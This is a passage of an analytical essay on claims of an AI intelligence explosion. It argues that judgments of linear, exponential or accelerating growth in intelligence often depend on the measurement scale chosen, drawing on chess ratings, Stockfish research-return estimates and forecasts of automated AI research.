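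Other writers attribute the limit to the world rather than the learner. On Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes a prediction by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the outcome is unpredictable for anyone. Smith thinks human intelligence may be near the point of diminishing returns, but that machines could still transform the economy because companies can run many copies of them and they can process far more data than any person.

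Even a small remaining gain in each decision can add up over many decisions, as a small advantage does over many hands of poker. An investor or insurer makes many such decisions, but a government may face a particular kind of crisis only once.

How close people are to Chollet's limit also depends on the scale used. Going from 98% to 99% of the best possible efficiency adds one percentage point but halves the waste. Chollet's comparison with a ball implies that such a gain is marginal, which may be right for someone learning chess from a few hundred games but wrong where each extra observation costs millions, as in drug trials. Nobody has measured how far people are from the limit on any broad set of tasks, so the claim that they are close to it is a conjecture.

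## Judging claims that intelligence is growing

Chollet thinks intelligence has little room left to grow. Many other writers expect an "intelligence explosion", an idea the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Whether progress would then speed up or slow down depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Both sides have looked for evidence in chess, which has one of the longest records of machine performance.

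### Exponential inputs and straight lines

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that believers in an explosion assume far too much growth. Some of their models are indeed extreme. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, and one of them relies on performance records such as chess ratings:

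1. Performance at chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil plausibly goes together with intelligence.
2. In all five fields, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best in a straight line.
3. Intelligence therefore grows less than proportionally with computing power.
4. For intelligence to grow exponentially, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially.

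The evidence for the second step is the study by Thompson and colleagues, in which a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 chess rating points. The first step is doubtful for chess engines, because an engine can gain hundreds of points without getting better at anything else.

Felten made an earlier version of the argument in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially. Felten suggested that skill at designing machines might grow in the same way. If so, a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

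### One program on four scales

We can test both arguments by rescaling the ratings. Suppose a program starts at 2000 and gains 37.6 points a year, close to the long-run pace of chess programs, while its opponent stays at 2000. The last column of the table uses a contrived scale, 1504 / (3504 − rating), which keeps every program rated below 3504 in the same order.

| Year | Rating | Odds against the opponent | Score against the opponent | Contrived scale |
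|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 2376 | 8.7 to 1 | 90% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2752 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% | 2 |
| 30 | 3128 | 661 to 1 | 99.8% | 4 |

The program's rating grows linearly, by 376 points per decade, while its odds grow exponentially, by 24% a year, and its score rises quickly and then levels off. On the contrived scale, the program becomes infinitely good in year 40, though its rating would then be only 3504. The program's games are the same in every column, so we can't use them to determine which kind of growth is real.

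Thorstad's third step does a little better than the second. On the win-odds scale, the historical line for chess makes strength equal to computing power raised to the power 0.6. Doubling computing power therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.52, so strength grows less than proportionally, but it does grow exponentially when computing power does.

However, this result depends on what counts as one contest. If we ignore draws, the program with twice the computing power wins 60% of single games. Its odds of winning are 1.88 to 1 in a best-of-three match and 2.21 to 1 in a best-of-five match. If the contest is a best-of-five match, doubling the computing power more than doubles the odds, so the returns are more than proportional.

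Thorstad makes a similar point with hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. On the historical trend line for chess, 33 million times the computing power would add about 1,800 rating points, which corresponds to odds of 35,000 to 1. All three figures could describe the same improvement. "33 million times as intelligent" sounds absurd mainly because nobody has defined a unit of intelligence, which a claim of "linear growth in intelligence" also requires.

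### Is the rating scale the natural one?

Felten addressed this problem in a follow-up post for Princeton CITP. He called the win-odds scale "ExpElo" and pointed out that exponentiating turns linear growth into exponential growth, while taking logarithms does the reverse. He therefore asked which scale best matches what people mean by intelligence at chess. He chose Elo ratings because chess officials had adopted them long before anyone used them to argue about AI, and because the American federation divides players into classes that are all 200 points wide.

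The first reason shows that nobody chose the scale to win this argument. It doesn't show that the scale measures intelligence in equal steps, because the officials wanted to predict results and rank players. The second reason adds little to the first, since Elo took the 200-point classes from Harkness's system.

A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we only have a ranking of players by strength, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate can't be evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of pictures a program mislabels.

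An error rate counts actual mistakes, which makes it better than a rating for many purposes. But we can't tell from it how fast a program is improving, and we can't tell from the weather forecasts in Thorstad's second step either. Their errors are measured in degrees, which nobody can rescale at will. Cutting an error from 4 degrees to 3 and cutting it from 2 to 1 both remove one degree, but the first removes a quarter of the error and the second removes half. Temperature measurements alone give us no reason to call these equal gains in intelligence.

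Thorstad invites critics of these measures to name better ones that consistently rise exponentially, and he wrote in 2024 that nobody had. Such a measure is now easy to name for AI models, since METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Over the same period, the Epoch index rose in straight lines. The two measures broadly agree about which models are better, and the Epoch index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. Exponential growth in the time horizon is therefore no stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion than linear growth in ratings is evidence against one.

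Thorstad also makes the harder demand that anyone who claims enormous growth in intelligence should explain why more intelligence would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines, and why it would bring great power over the world. Whatever scale is chosen, meeting this demand requires evidence about what the machines can do.

### Ten per cent more intelligent

The best-known philosophical defence of the explosion has the same weakness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases it on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and can build a machine with 110. According to the thesis, that machine can build one with 121, which can build one with 133, and after 49 generations the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent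 as people.

Taking the logarithm of each number gives 2 for people, 2.041 for the first machine and 2.083 for the second. Each generation adds 0.041, which is an increase of 2.1% at the start but only 1% by the end. The thesis, which is true on the original scale, is therefore false on this one, even though the same machines build the same successors.

Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument succeeds with one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, with which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. This rules out absurd scales but leaves many very different ones, because few people have a clear intuition about whether Einstein was 50% more intelligent than average or five times as intelligent.

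Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale. Chalmers describes a series in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, the machines reach 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and never get past about 121.4. If we instead score each machine by 1 / (121.4 − intelligence), the scores nearly double with every generation, so the same series shows explosive growth.

If someone builds a machine with an intelligence of 125 by another method, no machine in this series will ever match it, whichever scale we use. A useful claim about an explosion should therefore name something the machines will eventually surpass. Saying that every machine can build a better one isn't enough, because that is also true of the fading series.

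Chalmers does specify an endpoint, superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition compares two distances, so whether a system meets it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The forecasts that double the gap between the best and the median researcher depend on the scale in the same way. A list of tasks, such as proving a particular theorem or designing a drug that works, would be less dramatic but much easier to check.

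He also offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one capacity that improves itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The second capacity only has to reach any given level once the first is high enough. This condition depends on little more than how the systems are ranked, so it still holds under most rescalings. But for programming Chalmers again requires proportional increases, so that part of the argument depends on the scale. The argument also requires the two capacities to go together in machines, and chess engines show that we can't assume this.

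As evidence for the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. He also doubts that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was small. "Small" and "large" here refer to distances on different scales, so we can't compare them without more information.

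Two years later, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the 26 responses to his article had focused on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" teaches people to be even better teachers, who teach still better ones, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody works because everyone knows from experience that good teachers have not set off an explosion, whereas nobody has comparable experience with machines that design machines.

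### What one unit of performance is worth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further a machine would improve by reinvesting the improvements it has already made. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of neutrons released by the fissions that one neutron causes. The reaction doubled every two minutes with k at 1.0006, and would have died out if k had been below 1.

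Physicists can count neutrons, so they all get the same value for k. For intelligence, k would be the improvement in the next machine divided by the improvement in the present one, and its value would depend on the scale. On the original scale of the 10% example, each increase is 1.1 times the last, so k is 1.1. On the logarithmic scale, all the increases are equal, so k is 1.

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, but he also describes the opposing argument, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". It assumes that on most tasks, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains log(w). If it adds that gain to its original work, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so progress stops almost at once.

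The calculation adds performance to work, as if one unit of performance could do one unit of work. If we exponentiate the performance scale, 1,000 units of work give a performance of 1,000. Reinvesting this gives 2,000, then 3,000, and progress never stops. The two scales lead to different predictions about the world, even though both start from the same relation between work and performance, because each calculation makes a different unstated assumption about how much research work a better machine can do.

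Felten took a similar step in his first post. He assumed that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, and found that after T years it would grow like T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. If we measure the machine by its equivalent computing power and assume that it improves at a rate proportional to its performance, the forecast depends on which performance scale we use.

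| Performance scale | Performance at computing power C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | log(C) | Growth like T × log(T), barely faster than linear |
| Win odds at chess | C^0.6 | Growth like T^2.5 |
| Win odds at Hex, using Jones's training results | C^1.25 | Infinite in a finite time |

In the last row, a machine that starts out growing at 10% a year would reach infinity after 40 years. None of these forecasts is credible. Chess and Hex results show how well programs play, but not how much a better program would speed up the design of the next one, which has to be measured in research.

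Yudkowsky uses evidence from chess more cautiously. He accepts that exponentially more computing power brings only a linear rise in ratings, but adds that programs improved much faster than computers did. Deep Blue was rated around 2700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, was rated 3202 at 2.4 billion. Rybka therefore played better with about a fifth of the computing power, which is true however ratings are scaled. The comparison is imperfect, because the two ratings come from different pools and Deep Blue also used special chess chips, whose work these figures may not reflect.

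His evidence from evolution is weaker. He notes that *Homo erectus* didn't take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* had taken to become *Homo erectus*, and infers that gains in intelligence didn't require exponentially more evolution. This assumes the two steps were similar in size. If the second was much smaller but took as long, that would suggest diminishing returns. He also writes that humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get more than four times the real-world return on their intelligence. But "return" has no unit here, so the comparison can't show whether it grew more or less than proportionally to cortex.

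Another of Yudkowsky's arguments avoids the problem by using only time and computing speed. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Rescaling intelligence doesn't change this result. Yudkowsky doesn't take the figure literally, and the calculation ignores factories and experiments, which don't speed up when researchers think faster. But evidence could settle these objections, because they are about the world.

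The same is true of some of Thorstad's other objections. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, increased eighteenfold. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. We can count researchers, dollars and drugs, so these figures are much better evidence of diminishing returns than a straight-line rise in chess ratings.

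### Returns to research on Stockfish

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure such returns for Stockfish. They used a formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the amount of research and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, and λ describes how strongly additional research speeds up progress. The ratio r = λ / β is the "returns to research effort". In the long run, if research grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by r times 10% a year.

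Erdil and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether A should be a given record of progress X, its logarithm or its exponential. This choice matters a great deal for ratings. If we use the rating itself for A, a 60-point gain is 3% growth for an engine rated 2000, but only 2% if we shift the list's zero so that the same engine is rated 3000.

They avoided this by converting ratings into a saving in computing power. A lead of ΔE points counts as an efficiency gain of

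exp(ΔE / 143)

so 99 points are worth a doubling of speed. Efficiency in this sense is a resource equivalent, which doesn't depend on where the list has its zero. For the amount of research, they used the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which the Stockfish team tries out changes.

The data cover 2013 to 2024 and include 255 changes in efficiency. The best fit was β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, which gives r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. A cruder method, dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of research (23%), gives r = 2.4. That method works when both have been growing steadily for a long time, which wasn't true of Stockfish.

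Whether r is above or below 1 matters greatly in the debate about AI, and the Stockfish estimate of r depends on how many rating points we assume a doubling of speed is worth. If we halve that number, the same rise in ratings means twice as many doublings, and r also doubles.

| Points gained from doubling the speed | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| 277 | 0.3 |
| 99 (used by Erdil and colleagues) | 0.825 |
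| 82 | 1.0 |
| 35 | 2.3 |

Hippke's test of Stockfish 8 gave 277 at very low speeds, which hardly matter for a modern engine, and 35 at much higher speeds. Using a single conversion for the whole period can therefore put r on the wrong side of 1. Testers could avoid ratings by giving the newest Stockfish less and less time until it plays only as well as the 2013 version. Even then, the reduction in time might differ between fast and slow games. Erdil and colleagues similarly note that a new method in software may save more computation on large problems than on small ones.

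The data give some evidence that more testing led to faster progress. If testing had no effect, a result this strong would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the causation could partly run the other way, because people may have contributed more tests when the project looked promising. Counting tests also leaves out the programmers' thinking. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for the possible reverse causation and describe the evidence as weak.

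For the whole US economy, the same method gives an r of about 0.25, but the data don't clearly show that the number of researchers affected productivity at all.

### Software that improves AI research

The returns to research matter for AI because AI systems have started to do the research themselves. If they did all of it, making AI software twice as efficient would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research, I, would then grow along with A. With the Stockfish values, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. If β stayed the same but r were 1.5, each doubling would take about 15% less time than the one before, and progress would accelerate for as long as this continued.

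The meaning of the threshold at r = 1 therefore doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence. When r is above 1, each doubling of the number of AI researchers that fit on the same computers takes less time than the last. This holds only if A measures computing power saved. If researchers calculate A from a rating or a benchmark score, the conversion can move r across the threshold, as it can for Stockfish.

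Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues reviewed the debate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and reached a similar but cautious conclusion. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

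The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who wrote in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate as a whole rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

Much of the uncertainty concerns computing power for experiments. The number of AI researchers can grow without new computers, but each then has less computing power for testing ideas. According to an automatic summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allowing for this could cut the effective returns to about a third and put them below 1. Returns of 1.2 would fall to 0.4, and returns of 1.9 to about 0.6. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating.

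How much AI researchers could speed up software progress depends on how easily ideas can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a formula economists use for such questions. With one setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times, because they would still have to wait for experiments. That limit is still high, since a year's progress would take about 12 days.

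Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. The available data suggest it can't if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it may be possible if small experiments are enough to predict what works at a large scale. Information about how AI companies divide spending between human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers would be far more useful here than more benchmark scores. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this and other information that would help answer the question.

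### Counting in researchers and in years

Other forecasts measure AI by the number of people it could replace. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. It estimates that AI companies' computing power could grow 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which they use it 10-fold a year. The number of equivalent researchers would then grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

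Counting equivalent researchers is better than counting points of intelligence, because people are a real unit. But Forethought also describes AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, and that figure is much less reliable because it depends on the period chosen. Over a year, AI effort grows 25-fold, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% increase in human effort. Over a month, the same trends give increases of 31% and 0.33%, a ratio of only 94. Doubling times avoid this problem. At these rates, AI effort doubles every 79 days and human effort every 18 years, whichever period we use.

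Like other resource equivalents, the number of average mathematicians equivalent to an AI system may not exist. There is no such number if the system finds a proof that average mathematicians would not have found, however many of them worked on it.

Time saved is easier to understand. Forethought expects AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025. On that schedule, people would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929. The comparison uses only dates, so nobody has to decide how much progress a Moon landing represents.

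For future progress, though, we have to estimate the date when researchers would have reached a result without AI, and that estimate can depend on a scale we didn't notice choosing. Suppose the longest task that AI models can do rose from 20 hours to 40 last year, and that with the help of AI researchers it reaches 80 hours in the next six months. If the old trend was a doubling every year, a year's progress has taken half a year, a speed-up of 2. If it was 20 extra hours a year, two years' progress has taken half a year, a speed-up of 4. The five-week estimate has the same problem, since it depends on what another year at today's pace would bring.

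Past acceleration can be just as uncertain. The record on the Epoch index rose by 6 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 points a year after that. If we count every point below the September 2024 record as 2.33 points, the record rises by 14 points a year throughout and the acceleration disappears, while every model keeps its rank. The ranks alone don't rule out this scale, though it would be an odd one to choose and the date of the change would still need explaining. The case for a real acceleration is stronger if the computing power needed for a fixed result has also started to halve in less time.

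### A checklist for claims about growth

The table sorts common claims by whether any order-preserving rescaling of skill or intelligence could change whether they are true. A claim that no such rescaling affects can still be false, for example because it compares ratings from separate pools.

| Kind of claim | Example | Survives rescaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Stockfish is better at chess than Carlsen | Yes |
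| Date of overtaking | Engines overtook the best human player in 2006 | Yes |
| Resource equivalent | The new program plays as well as the old one with a tenth of the computing power | Yes |
| Trend in a resource | The computing power needed for this result halves every year | Yes |
| Time saved in research | AI helped a team get a result in five weeks that would have taken a year | Yes, if the year is a sound estimate |
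| Rate of growth | AI became 10% more intelligent this year | No |
| Shape of growth | Chess skill grows linearly, or exponentially | No |
| Acceleration | Intelligence is growing faster than before | No |
| Comparison of gaps | The system is as far above people as people are above mice | No |
| Multiple | The new model is 100 times smarter | No |

If a claim fails, the person making it can often repair it by saying what people would observe. For example, they could replace "the model is ten times smarter" with "the model finishes the same research in a tenth of the time".
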